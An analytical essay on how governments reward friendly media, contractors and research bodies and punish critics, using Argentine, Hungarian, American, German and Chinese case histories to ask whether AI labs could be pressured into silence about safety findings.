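A newspaper's report on government corruption is a closer parallel to a lab's safety finding, because officials may prefer that the public never see either. In *Government Advertising and Media Coverage of Corruption Scandals*, Di Tella and Franceschelli (2011) studied the four main newspapers in Argentina from 1998 to 2007. They measured how much of each day's front page dealt with corruption in the current national government, then compared the monthly totals with government spending on advertising in each paper.

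When the government spent more on a newspaper, the newspaper gave less space to scandals. The size of the link depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Change in front pages about corruption for each extra million pesos of monthly advertising |
|---|---|
| Allowing for differences between newspapers and between months | −1.99 |
| Each newspaper only with itself under the same president | −0.87 |
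| The same, also allowing for a trend during each presidency | −0.53 |

A change of a million pesos was very large. A more typical change of one standard deviation, or 260,000 pesos, was associated with 0.23 of a front page less each month under the middle comparison.

The estimated link fell by more than half, from 1.99 to 0.87, once the researchers allowed for lasting political sympathies between presidents and newspapers. A left-wing president may like a left-wing newspaper and buy more advertising in it, and the newspaper may go easy on a president it agrees with, without any bargain between them. Sympathy alone does not easily explain the rest of the link, which moves up and down within a single presidency. The link also vanished when the researchers looked at scandals that did not involve the government. The 0.87 estimate is the least certain and passes only a lenient test of statistical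 significance.

Di Tella and Franceschelli describe their result as a correlation, not a clear causal story. The government may have paid for silence, or it may have cut its spending after a critical story. Either would threaten a newspaper's independence. But the study could not rule out innocent explanations. The government might not want its advertisements printed next to corruption stories, for example, or a scandal might sell so many newspapers that private advertisers buy up the space.

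Two Argentine cases show retaliation more directly. In December 2002 the newspaper *Río Negro* reported on a bribery scandal that implicated the governor of Neuquén province, and the province began to withdraw its advertising the same month. Argentina's Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that this had violated the newspaper's right to free speech. In 2005 a government official said that the critical magazine *Noticias* would receive no government advertising because of a "political decision". The magazine's editor said that private advertising fell by half after it sued, even though circulation was growing. Many large advertisers in Argentina depended on the government for their prices or licences. Defence contractors that drop a blacklisted AI lab depend on the government in a similar way.

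Advertising figures can also understate how much a newspaper owes a government, because they leave out other favours. In April 2004 government advertising was less than 5 per cent of all advertising in *Clarín*, Argentina's best-selling daily. But when foreign creditors threatened to take over its owner, Congress passed a law limiting foreign ownership of cultural businesses to 30 per cent.

### How a quarrel in Hungary separated favours from readership

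State-owned companies that advertise heavily in a friendly newspaper may be rewarding it, or they may just want to reach its readers. In *Media Capture through Favor Exchange*, Szeidl and Szucs (2017) found a way to distinguish these motives in Hungary. The figures below come from this 2017 draft; the paper was published in 2021.

Until 2015 most of the private media close to Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, belonged to the business group of his former college roommate, Lajos Simicska. The group included the daily *Magyar Nemzet*, the free daily *Metropol* and several billboard companies. In February 2015 several of *Magyar Nemzet*'s leading journalists resigned on the same day, and Simicska publicly insulted Orbán. The share of state-owned companies' newspaper advertising placed in Simicska's two dailies fell from 60 per cent before the quarrel to 20 per cent after it.

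That fall is not yet proof of a political motive. Perhaps readers had deserted the two papers, in which case any sensible advertiser would have left. Szeidl and Szucs therefore looked at private companies, which also want readers but have less reason to reward or punish an owner for his politics. The private companies did not change how they divided their advertising. The researchers could then subtract one change from the other, a method called difference-in-differences:

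- Change among state-owned companies: 20 − 60 = −40 percentage points
- Change among private companies: 0
- Difference: −40 − 0 = −40 percentage points

The subtraction removes anything that would affect both groups of advertisers, such as a fall in circulation, a recession or a new rival newspaper. Any remaining difference must come from something that changed only for state-owned companies, and the quarrel is the obvious candidate.

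The method depends on the assumption that both groups would have kept behaving alike if the two men had stayed friends. That assumption would be wrong if the state lottery and the state transport companies had happened to start looking for a different kind of customer in the same month as the quarrel. It cannot be proved, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the quarrel. But the researchers could check whether the same pattern appeared at other times, including when an outlet gained political favour.

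| Event | Share of state-owned companies' advertising | Share of private companies' advertising |
|---|---|---|
| Simicska's group, which had bought billboard companies in 2009, sees Orbán win the 2010 election | On these billboards, rises from 30% to over 80% | Stays below 30% |
| The group buys *Metropol* in 2011 | In *Metropol*, rises from 20% to 50% in one month | Stays low |
| Simicska and Orbán quarrel in 2015 | In his two dailies, falls from 60% to 20% | Does not change |

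Coincidence could explain one of these events, but hardly all of them. State-owned companies would have needed a new target audience each time Simicska's holdings or his friendship with Orbán changed, while private companies never saw a reason to change theirs. Because billboards carry no journalism, they also help rule out the possibility that the government wanted to support conservative journalism.

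The study also shows that after the quarrel, the share of *Magyar Nemzet*'s articles about government corruption rose from the low level of another pro-government daily to the much higher level of the main left-wing one. The opposite happened at Origo, a leading news website. After a business group with ties to an ally of Orbán bought it in 2016, Origo reported less on corruption than a similar website did, and state-owned companies advertised on it more.

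This is weaker evidence about how money affects journalism. Because of the quarrel, *Magyar Nemzet* lost its state advertising and several senior journalists, and its owner turned against the prime minister. Any of these changes could have led to more articles about corruption. The published version, *Media Capture Through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2021), used a statistical model to separate the owner's opinions from the exchange of favours, and concluded that both were important. Unlike the comparison of advertising shares, that conclusion depends on the model's assumptions.

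The published paper also suggests that a government can change what the press prints without threatening anyone. Government advertising makes newspapers more profitable for friendly investors to own, so more newspapers end up with friendly owners. In AI, public contracts and equity stakes could in principle influence who finances labs in the same way.

In the 2017 draft, Szeidl and Szucs estimated that favouring a connected outlet with a dollar of advertising cost the government about $1.90. This is a rare real-world estimate of τ, the cost of rewarding an outlet in Besley and Prat's model.

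More recent figures suggest that the practice continued after 2016, when the study's data end. *Magyar Hírlap*, a smaller pro-government daily that the researchers used as a comparison for coverage, sold 7,800 copies a day in 2014. By the early 2020s the industry estimated that it sold 3,000 at most, and in the summer of 2022 it stopped printing a daily edition, according to Telex's *Fidesz-friendly media outlets did not necessarily need readers to attract billions* (2026). Yet the prime minister's Cabinet Office spent 2.43 billion forints on advertising in it between 2020 and March 2024, according to State Media Monitor's *Magyar Hirlap*. From 2020 to 2023 this advertising equalled about 55 per cent of the publisher's turnover, though the money passed through other companies, so the publisher may not have received all of it. These figures have no comparison group, but it is hard to believe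 that the Cabinet Office bought the advertising mainly to reach readers.

### Researchers and results that never appear

When a newspaper ignores a scandal, researchers can detect the omission if a rival prints the story. Di Tella and Franceschelli therefore counted, for each newspaper, the scandals it had not reported but another newspaper already had. Scientists who work for a funder are harder to study, because often nobody else has run the same experiment. Labs that test their own unreleased models are harder to study for the same reason.

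A confidential survey of researchers can reveal requests to delay, change or drop a result, including requests that the researchers refused. It cannot easily show how common such requests are, because people with a grievance may be keener to reply, and people who gave in may be less willing to admit it. A survey also needs a comparison group. If 20 per cent of researchers with government funding reported pressure, that would suggest pressure is more common with government funding if only 5 per cent of privately funded researchers reported it, but not if 40 per cent did.

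### From thousands of applications to a handful of labs

The general findings apply to AI labs better than the numbers do. Officials in several countries used their discretion to help friends, and in the American and Hungarian cases they also withdrew benefits from opponents or former friends. There is no obvious reason why officials who decide on AI contracts and licences would behave differently. But the estimate of 3.94 percentage points describes importers who applied for a scarce exemption in one scheme, so it would be a mistake to apply it to an export licence.

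A small number of labs also makes it hard to rule out chance. Suppose there are five labs, officials punish one, and that lab's public criticism then falls more than any other's. Even if the punishment had no effect, that lab would show the largest fall one time in five. Researchers usually want that chance to be below one in twenty. The Argentine study covered only four newspapers, but it did so for almost ten years and under four presidents, which gave it 466 monthly observations. Labs change too fast for such a long comparison. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in one year, so many things besides politics could explain any change in its public statements over that year.

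A more serious problem is that labs watch one another, so punishing one may change how the others behave. Difference-in-differences requires a comparison group that the event did not affect, and private advertisers in Hungary seem to have been such a group. Suppose that each of five labs makes ten critical statements a year until officials punish one of them. The punished lab then makes four a year, and the other four labs, out of fear, make six each. The true effect on the punished lab is a loss of six statements a year, but a researcher who used the other labs as the comparison group would subtract their loss of four and report an effect of only two. The reported effect would be even smaller if the punishment frightened the other labs more.

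The Hungarian quarrel also raises the possibility that a punished organisation becomes more outspoken, as *Magyar Nemzet* did once it had no state advertising left to lose. If so, an observer would have to look for silence among the labs that officials had not punished. None of the studies of companies and newspapers here measured this silence, though interviewers can at least ask people who work on AI policy about it.

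Private customers would not always be a reliable comparison either. If a supply chain risk designation leads defence contractors to drop a lab, their choice reflects the government's decision as well as the quality of the lab's models. Foreign companies with no American defence work would be a better comparison, unless the penalty was an export order that cut them off too.

The Argentine method of counting missing scandals could help to show whether labs keep quiet about faults for political or commercial reasons. Outside researchers could test several labs' public models for the same faults, some embarrassing to the government and others only to the labs. They could then record which faults each lab acknowledged and how quickly.

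## Case histories: defence contractors and military research bodies

A case history, unlike a statistical study, can follow an unwelcome finding from the researcher who made it to the general who disliked it. The American military has paid outside organisations for research since the 1940s and has quarrelled with several of them. RAND sometimes released less than its researchers knew. JASON, MIT and Google each lost or gave up military work and survived.

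### RAND and the Air Force

RAND, a non-profit research organisation in California, began in the late 1940s with a single client, the future US Air Force. When Henry Rowen became its president in the 1960s, the Defense Department, the Air Force and NASA still accounted for more than 90 per cent of its contracts (Grimes, *Henry S. Rowen, 90, RAND Chief Who Quit in Pentagon Papers Case*).

RAND did not always tell the Air Force what it wanted to hear, according to *Roundtable on Mai Elliott. RAND in Southeast Asia*, by the historians Martini, Brigham and colleagues (2010). In 1964 two RAND researchers, Joseph Zasloff and John Donnell, interviewed captured Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam. They concluded that the insurgents believed in their cause and that American firepower was driving peasants to join them. They reported this to the American commander, General Westmoreland,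 and then to officials in Washington. RAND published the report in March 1965, and American policy did not change.

Some of RAND's managers now wanted findings that officials could act on. Leon Goure, a specialist on the Soviet Union, took over the project and concluded that the Viet Cong feared air power most and that bombing did not turn peasants against the Americans. RAND's Vietnam budget rose very quickly from $100,000 to $1 million, and much of the new money came from the Air Force. Although the increase looks like a reward for Goure's findings, the Pentagon would probably have spent more on Vietnam research anyway, because the United States was sending its first ground troops at about that time. Goure's colleagues protested that he was misreading the interviews, and RAND sent people to check his work, but it did not pull him out of Vietnam until April 1967.

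The Pentagon seems to have influenced what the public learned from RAND mostly by promoting the studies it liked. In April 1970 RAND produced a confidential report predicting a bloodbath if the Americans left Vietnam. The Pentagon declassified it a month later and gave it to the press. But a 1966 paper by David Mozingo that anticipated a North Vietnamese offensive in the South stayed in internal review until the Tet offensive of 1968 had proved him right. RAND then released it. Mozingo was convinced that RAND had not wanted the paper released, though some of the reviewers' criticism may have been fair.

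Critics at RAND usually kept their jobs as long as they criticised in private. Gerald Hickey's 1962 report offended powerful people in the Pentagon, but he stayed on RAND's payroll in Vietnam longer than any other researcher. The reaction was much harsher in October 1969, when six researchers published a letter calling for American withdrawal. Many colleagues argued that RAND owed the government the discretion a lawyer owes a client, and that the letter had endangered the Air Force's funding. This is close to a chilling effect, since staff expected a penalty and pressured one another. There may have been more of it than historians could find. RAND commissioned Elliott's book, and a "file-clearing effort" had destroyed much of the internal correspondence she would have needed.

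In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American decisions on Vietnam. The Defense Department announced that it was cancelling RAND's security clearance, which could have shut the organisation down. RAND's chairman, Newton Minow, describes his response in *Newton Minow recalls what happened to Rand*. He told the deputy defense secretary, David Packard, that he would hold a news conference the next morning to explain that the department itself had sent Ellsberg to RAND with a top-secret clearance. Packard revealed that the order to cancel RAND's clearance had come directly from the president, asked for a few days, and restored RAND's clearance.

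This is Minow's own recollection, and it reflects well on him. The leak was also a real breach of security, so the cancellation was not clearly retaliation for anything RAND had said. But if Minow is right, RAND's ability to embarrass the government in public helped save it.

RAND had begun to diversify before the leak, when Rowen moved some analysts to social welfare work. The scandal and funding cuts as the war wound down pushed it further towards clients outside the Defense Department, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. In an interview published by Columbia University, an earlier chairman, Frank Stanton, recalled asking the Pentagon for a little extra on each job so that RAND could save up for studies it might want to do without Air Force approval. He could not remember the Air Force ever vetoing a proposal.

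### JASON's several customers

JASON is a group of about 40 scientists, many of them professors, who spend their summers on technical studies for the Pentagon and other agencies. Most of its reports are secret, so its independence consists mainly of telling officials things they may not want to hear. In 1967, for example, it wrote a secret report against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam.

JASON chooses its own members, which led to its first serious break with the Pentagon. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to appoint three members, according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. JASON refused, and DARPA ended a contract that had lasted 42 years. Another Pentagon office began sponsoring the group about three months later. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, this was a fight over control rights, and JASON gave up a sponsor to keep them. It could afford to lose DARPA's funding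 because $2.25 million of its $3.75 million budget came from outside the Defense Department, according to Nautilus Institute figures.

In 2019 JASON's new sponsor dropped it too. JASON worked through a contract between the Pentagon and MITRE, a non-profit that managed the group's affairs. Any agency could order a study under that contract, according to FAS's *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. On 28 March, days before the contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for its replacement and offered to buy a single study instead. Because all of JASON's customers bought studies through the same contract, one office could cut the others off from the group.

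The Pentagon said ending the arrangement made "economic sense". Officials told Inside Defense that Mike Griffin, the Pentagon's technology chief, thought JASON was no longer worth funding. It cost about $7 million a year, or 0.001 per cent of a $700 billion defence budget. The saving was trivial, though a cheap programme can still be poor value. The decision was discretionary and selective, but nobody has shown that it was punishment for a particular report, so on the evidence so far it fails the third test of patronage. JASON's chairman declined to blame politics, and another member would say only that it was "a very delicate time". They may have had no complaint, or they may have been careful because they still needed a sponsor.

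The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, had JASON studies under way and did not want to lose them. It announced in April that it would step in and in June signed an eight-month contract worth $5 million, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Awards MITRE Corp. $5M Contract for JASON Studies* (2019). Aftergood's *Congress Members Speak Up for JASONs* (2019) reported that members of Congress from both parties also protested to the Pentagon. Congress then ordered the Pentagon to keep using the group. When the Pentagon still requested no money for it, the House added $3 million, according to FAS's *JASON Abides*.

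JASON's other customers protected it from one official's decision, but might not have been enough against a president's. The nuclear agency belonged to the same administration as Griffin and could act only because nobody above it objected. In RAND's case the president himself gave the order, so a second government customer would have helped much less.

### Refusals by MIT and Google

In 1969, students and staff at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) pressed the university to stop working on weapons. Its Instrumentation Laboratory designed guidance systems for missiles and the Apollo spacecraft. That October, MIT decided to refuse weapons contracts and move the laboratory towards civilian research. The laboratory's founder, Charles Stark Draper, retired. He warned that there was too little civilian money to keep all of his researchers, according to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I.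 T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy* (1969).

In May 1970 MIT announced that it would give up the laboratory, and in July 1973 the laboratory became an independent non-profit organisation named after Draper. MIT had to replace about $5 million a year that the laboratory had contributed to general overheads, according to The Boston Globe (1971). The loss was painful but bearable, since it equalled a tenth of the main campus's roughly $50 million a year in federal research money.

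MIT's exit was only partial, because it kept its other defence laboratory, Lincoln. Weapons work also continued at Draper. Wiltshire's *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection* reports that nuclear guidance systems still dominated the laboratory's priorities in 1980, and that many scholars around MIT kept up their ties with it. The Pentagon kept its supplier, so it had little reason to punish the university. Leaving can also be harder than it was for MIT. Time's *M.I.T. and the Pentagon* notes that when Cornell University tried to sell its aeronautical laboratory, New York's attorney general sued to block the sale.

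In 2018 Google held an 18-month contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. When news of the contract came out in March, several employees resigned and more than 4,000 signed a petition against it. On 1 June Google told staff that it would work on Maven until March 2019 and then not renew the contract, according to The Intercept (2018). The Intercept's sources said that Google had not ruled out other military AI contracts, but Bloomberg News' *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (2018) cites an email among the petitioners that said the company would not pursue similar ones.

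The government does not seem to have formally penalised Google for the refusal. Four months later Google was still in the running for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, but it chose to withdraw, saying that the deal would be inconsistent with its principles (*Google drops out of bidding for massive Pentagon cloud contract*, 2018). Google therefore gave up the Maven work and a chance at a much larger contract that it might not have won. The Pentagon's AI office gave Google one of its July 2025 awards, after the company had changed its weapons policy. By May 2026 Google had another Pentagon AI contract, and its employees appeared to have much less leverage than in 2018 (Nolan, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

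Anthropic fared much worse after its own refusal, and a federal appeals court upheld its blacklisting in September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Several differences between the two refusals might explain this, though two cases cannot show which mattered most. Google finished its contract and declined a new one, while Anthropic refused to change the terms of an existing relationship. Different officials ran the Pentagon. Google was also easy to replace, since Microsoft and Amazon apparently took over Maven work, according to Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018*.

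### Darleen Druyun's private favours

Officials can also misuse their discretion for non-political reasons. In 2002 Darleen Druyun, the Air Force's top procurement official, was negotiating a $23 billion plan to lease tanker aircraft from Boeing while discussing a job for herself at the company. She agreed to a higher price than she thought appropriate and later called it a "parting gift", according to Government Executive's *Path to Perdition* (2004). She also gave Boeing a competitor's pricing data. That year she accepted a settlement from Boeing on a delayed NATO contract, partly because her daughter and son-in-law worked at the company. She later said the settlement was too low.

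Boeing gave her a job at $250,000 a year, more than double her government pay, with a $50,000 signing bonus, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. She later spent nine months in prison. In 2006 Boeing agreed to pay $615 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle this case and a separate one involving rocket launches, according to Satellite Today (2006).

Druyun's favours were discretionary and selective, so they pass the first two tests of patronage. They fail the third because Boeing repaid her with jobs, and nothing suggests she wanted the company to support a politician or keep quiet about the Air Force. The case does resemble patronage in that she and Boeing dealt with each other for years, and favours on one contract affected the next.

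The case also suggests that a trade of benefits for silence would be hard to prove. Prosecutors had a job and a salary to investigate, yet Druyun confessed only after failing a lie detector test, and she admitted inventing diaries to support her first story. An official who renews a licence because a lab has stopped complaining might receive nothing that an investigator could trace.

### Fewer contractors

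Boeing is one of five companies left from a much larger industry. The Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022) put the fall at 51 to 5 prime contractors, the companies that deal directly with the Pentagon on large projects. That figure comes from a 2002 commission and describes the 1990s. The department's counts by type of weapon show when the suppliers disappeared:

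| Weapon | American contractors in 1990 | In 1998 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The contractors that survived consolidation ought to have strong bargaining power, because an army with one maker of tracked vehicles cannot easily threaten to buy elsewhere. Only 15 to 40 per cent of the money for major weapons and equipment goes through competitive contracts. But the Pentagon is often the only customer, and the government can stop its suppliers from merging. Lockheed Martin's planned merger with Aerojet Rocketdyne collapsed in February 2022 after the Federal Trade Commission sued to block it, as the Heritage Foundation's *Promoting Defense Industry Competition for National Security’s—Not Competition’s—Sake* recounted. The Defense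 Department also says that studies have found no strong link between consolidation and higher prices, although one would expect such a link if having fewer suppliers simply made each one stronger.

Shleifer and Vishny's bargaining rule, which splits the gain from a deal equally, helps explain why counting suppliers is not enough. Suppose a missile contract is worth 100, and without it the contractor could make only 5 elsewhere and the Pentagon could get only 10. The contract adds 85, so the contractor ends up with half of that plus its original 5, or 47.5. The easily replaced AI lab in the earlier example, which could make 40 from other customers, ended up with nearly as much, 45.

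The two companies get almost the same amount, but a breakdown costs the missile maker 42.5 and the lab only 5. Although the missile maker is harder to replace, the lab can better afford to refuse because it has outside income. This protection lasts only while the government leaves that income alone. If a blacklisting cut it from 40 to 20, refusing would cost the lab 25 instead of 5.

The Pentagon's report covers suppliers and prices, and nobody can infer from either whether the five remaining contractors criticise defence policy more or less than the 51 did.

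### Survivors and confounded causes

Hand-picked cases can show that a research group can survive losing its main military sponsor, or that an AI company can turn down the Pentagon without formal punishment, but not how often either happens. Historians are more likely to write about organisations that survive a quarrel. If 20 advisory groups lost a sponsor and 15 closed, most of the published histories might still be about the five that survived.

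The Navy abolished its 73-year-old research advisory committee at about the time that the Pentagon dropped JASON. JASON survived, and having other customers may have helped, but it also had a champion in Representative Jim Cooper, who chaired the House subcommittee on nuclear weapons, and it was working on studies that the nuclear agency wanted finished. Later closures would provide more cases to compare, though it can be difficult to decide what counts as a closure. *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (Riddle, 2026) reports that hundreds of federal science advisers have lost their positions since President Trump took office. *Air Force, civilian staff dispute status of China Aerospace Studies Institute* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the institute's director said a decision by the Air Force would effectively end it, while the Air Force said its mission would continue.

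The possible protections also tend to occur together. JASON had several sponsors, but many of its members also had university posts, so losing a contract threatened the group more than their livelihoods. RAND's analysts depended on RAND for their salaries. If JASON was franker than RAND, its members' outside income might explain that better than its number of sponsors. MIT and Google both had outside income and could leave without cutting off the Pentagon's supply, so their cases cannot separate the effects of those two advantages either.

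## Case histories: national champions and captured regulators

RAND, JASON and MIT worked for the military, but governments can be just as attached to companies that sell them very little, because those companies have become sources of national pride or because officials have assured the public that an industry is safe. The state may then shield a favoured company from its critics, as German officials did with the payments company Wirecard, or punish it for criticising the state, as Chinese officials seem to have done with Ant Group.

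The same government could both shield an AI lab and punish it. Officials might defend the lab's models against outside researchers one month and threaten its export licence the next, after it complained about a trade rule. Shielding the lab discourages outsiders who may know of a danger it denies from speaking up, and punishing it discourages its own staff from doing so.

### Wirecard's critics

Wirecard belonged to the DAX 30, an index of Germany's leading shares, and handled payments for 250,000 merchants. In January and February 2019, the *Financial Times* reported suspicious accounting at the company, and its share price plunged. On 18 February, the German financial regulator, BaFin, banned new short positions in Wirecard for two months. BaFin had never before banned short selling of a single stock, according to BloombergQuint's *Germany Bans New Wirecard Short Sales in Unprecedented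 Move*.

A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. Short sellers therefore have a reason to look for fraud that other investors miss, but also a reason to spread false rumours. The German authorities suspected them of doing the latter to Wirecard. BaFin also cited the company's "importance for the economy", according to The Economist's *Shooting the messenger*, and the shares rose 16 per cent after the regulator stepped in.

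In April BaFin filed criminal complaints against short sellers and two *Financial Times* journalists, Dan McCrum and Stefania Palma. Almost two months earlier, a surveillance unit at the Frankfurt exchange had reviewed more than half the trading in Wirecard and found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg News' *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). BaFin could see more trading data than the exchange could, so it may have had grounds for suspicion when the exchange did not.

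On 22 June 2020 Wirecard announced that €1.9 billion it had claimed to hold was missing. The German government told the Bundestag that Munich prosecutors had informed BaFin on 3 September that they intended to drop the case against the two journalists. MarketBeat (2020) reported that the prosecutors had found the journalists' reporting "fundamentally accurate" and had no evidence that they had passed on inside information.

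Anyone at Wirecard who knew the money did not exist had an obvious reason to hide the fact, and the chief executive, Markus Braun, also had a loan that depended on the share price. The analyst Neil Campling said that in January 2019 he sent German regulators the company's filings about the loan, according to GlobalCapital's *Reckoning begins for BaFin after it pursued Wirecard foes, not fraudsters*. He noticed that Wirecard issued more good news whenever its shares fell towards €95, the price at which the lender could demand repayment.

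BaFin's own motive is less clear. *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020), by ESMA, the European Union's securities regulator, examined how the German authorities supervised Wirecard's accounts, but not the ban on short selling. It found that BaFin had reported to the finance ministry often and in detail, sometimes before acting, which gave the ministry a chance to object. The reviewers saw no evidence that the ministry had tried to influence BaFin, but they did not have full records of the telephone calls. They also found that a few members of BaFin's market abuse team had traded Wirecard securities. BaFin said that none of them was directly responsible for supervising the company.

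The ban was discretionary and selective, so it meets the first two criteria for patronage. It seems not to meet the third, since there is no sign that Wirecard gave politicians support or silence in return. BaFin apparently protected a national champion because it believed in the company, or at least feared the effects of its collapse. The consequences for the journalists were much the same as they would have been under patronage.

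The newspaper kept reporting anyway. In Besley and Prat's terms, a German government has few ways to reward a newspaper in London, so buying the newspaper's silence would be expensive. German officials could still threaten its reporters with prosecution, but a newspaper with most of its business in Germany would have had more to fear. Foreign testers might give similar protection against a government that shields its own AI labs, if that government does not control their access to the models.

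Börsen-Zeitung's *Grounds for a gentle rebuke* reported that ESMA judged BaFin's later reform a success on the whole, but still wanted it to have more independence from the German government and stricter disclosure of employees' trades.

### Ant Group's cancelled listing

Ant Group is a Chinese online finance company affiliated with the retailer Alibaba. In autumn 2020 it was preparing to sell a record $34.5 billion of shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) reports that on 24 October Ant's founder, Jack Ma, told a meeting of bankers and regulators that China's financial supervision was outdated. He compared it to running an airport with the methods of a railway station.

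On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and two Ant executives. The next day the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing, two days before trading was due to start, and Ant then suspended the Hong Kong sale too. Taipei Times (2020) reported that the exchange cited regulatory changes and a possible failure to meet disclosure requirements but gave no details. The China Project's *Ant Group IPO suspended after Jack Ma criticizes regulators* (2020) noted at the time that the exact reasons were unclear.

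Protecting investors was a respectable reason to stop Ant's share sale. Regulators had just warned that Ant would face the same capital restrictions as banks, according to *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group* (Chen and Frost, 2020). A lender that has to keep more capital behind each loan usually earns a lower return, which makes its shares worth less. Investors who bought at the old price might have lost a lot of money within weeks.

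But this does not explain why officials waited until two days before trading. Verdict relayed a Reuters report that Ma's speech prompted senior political officials to raise the matter with regulators. If that is right, the speech probably affected the timing, even if stricter rules were coming anyway. The regulators may have had a sound case against Ant for some time and found political backing for it only after Ma embarrassed them. If he had kept quiet, Ant might well have listed on schedule and faced the new rules later. In that case, the decision would be at least partly retaliation.

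The roles in this case are the reverse of those at Wirecard. Here the regulators worried about a financial danger, while Ma wanted lighter supervision and had billions of dollars at stake. Even when a government is right about bank capital, its response can teach other founders that they will suffer for criticizing it publicly.

### Chinese AI labs and their researchers

Chinese AI labs may be in a position like Ant's before the speech, since the state values them highly and has many ways to hurt them. The best-known is DeepSeek, whose R1 model attracted worldwide attention in January 2025. Osawa and Liu report in *DeepSeek, a National Treasure in China, is Now Being Closely Guarded* that within about two months its executives had restricted foreign travel for some research staff. Officials in Zhejiang province, where DeepSeek's parent company is based, also began screening investors before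 they could meet the lab's managers.

It is hard to tell how much of the pressure to restrict travel by Chinese AI employees came from the state. In *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, The Decoder could not establish whether the company or the authorities had imposed the limits. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that engineers at several firms have had to hand their passports to their employers. Managers sometimes described this as company policy and sometimes as government guidance.

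By May 2026, Chinese government agencies had begun requiring leading AI specialists at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before travelling overseas, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026), which relied on anonymous sources. Beijing had restricted travel by academics and executives of state-owned companies for years, but extending the restrictions to private AI firms was new, according to Fortune (2026). In April officials had also told Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company founded in China and based in Singapore, and had stopped Manus's co-founders from leaving China.

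Travel permits let officials put pressure on an individual researcher without harming the lab's business. A researcher who is refused one may lose the chance to attend a conference, take a foreign job or visit family, so someone who needs permission every year has a reason to avoid annoying the people who grant it. But the reported purpose of the restrictions is to keep technology and talent in China, and none of these reports describes officials refusing a permit because of a safety paper. The restrictions give the state a way to punish researchers for what they say, but they are poor evidence that it does so.

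At least one Chinese lab has publicly discussed the dangers of its models. In a September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek acknowledged that attackers could get the model to produce dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that users could retrain an openly released model in ways that weakened its safeguards.

This is real disclosure, but it is only modest evidence of independence, because DeepSeek lets anyone download R1 and outside researchers could have found these faults. The faults also embarrassed DeepSeek more than the Chinese government. A better test would be whether a lab, Chinese or American, publishes a fault in a system that its government has just praised.

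### The Atomic Energy Commission and its own scientists

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is an older example of a state that punished insiders. It made nuclear weapons, and in 1954 Congress told it both to promote civilian nuclear power and to regulate its safety. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992) is the fullest account of what followed. Walker wrote it as historian of the agency that took over the AEC's regulatory work, but he says it let him see every relevant document and left the conclusions to him.

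In 1963 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) started a programme at the Livermore laboratory in California to study how fallout and other radiation harmed people. The University of California ran the laboratory with AEC money. John Gofman, a physician and chemist who had studied under the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, led the programme, and the biophysicist Arthur Tamplin led one of its groups.

The quarrel grew out of a paper by Tamplin that mostly supported the AEC's position. In 1969 the physicist Ernest Sternglass argued that fallout from bomb tests had caused a very large number of infant deaths. Tamplin calculated that Sternglass had overstated the effect at least a hundredfold, but his own estimates still came to as many as 8,000 fetal and 4,000 infant deaths. John Totter, who ran the AEC's biology and medicine division, liked the rebuttal but not the new estimates. He suggested that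 Tamplin publish the rebuttal in the magazine *Environment* and send the estimates to a refereed technical journal.

Totter had scientific objections to the estimates, and requests for expert review are ordinary. But his division also worried about alarming the public, and his plan would have given general readers the reassuring half of the paper and specialists the disturbing half. Tamplin refused. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* published his article that December, and the AEC did not try to stop it.

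By then Gofman and Tamplin had turned to nuclear power stations. They calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of 0.17 rads a year (a rad is a unit of absorbed radiation), there would be 17,000 more cancers each year. They wanted the limit cut to a tenth of that. The AEC's staff replied that the whole population could not receive such a dose, because the limits applied at the boundary of a plant. One commissioner estimated that all the nuclear plants built or planned would cause less than one extra cancer a year.

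In part, Gofman and Tamplin were asking what the rules would allow, while the AEC was asking what the plants would actually do. The AEC's own regulatory staff also thought the limits were too loose and had proposed larger cuts than Gofman and Tamplin wanted. The commissioners approved lower numerical limits early in 1970, but the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC made them back down. So some of the pressure to protect the industry came from Congress.

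The commissioners also considered requiring laboratory scientists to clear their public statements with the AEC. Seaborg argued hard against it, and they decided to let other scientists answer Gofman and Tamplin. At Livermore, however, associate director Roger Batzel pressed Tamplin to change a conference paper that called for a halt to building new reactors. Gofman and Tamplin later said that Batzel had left little but the prepositions and conjunctions. Walker thought this was exaggerated because the paper Tamplin delivered was still forceful, but he called the censorship indefensible.

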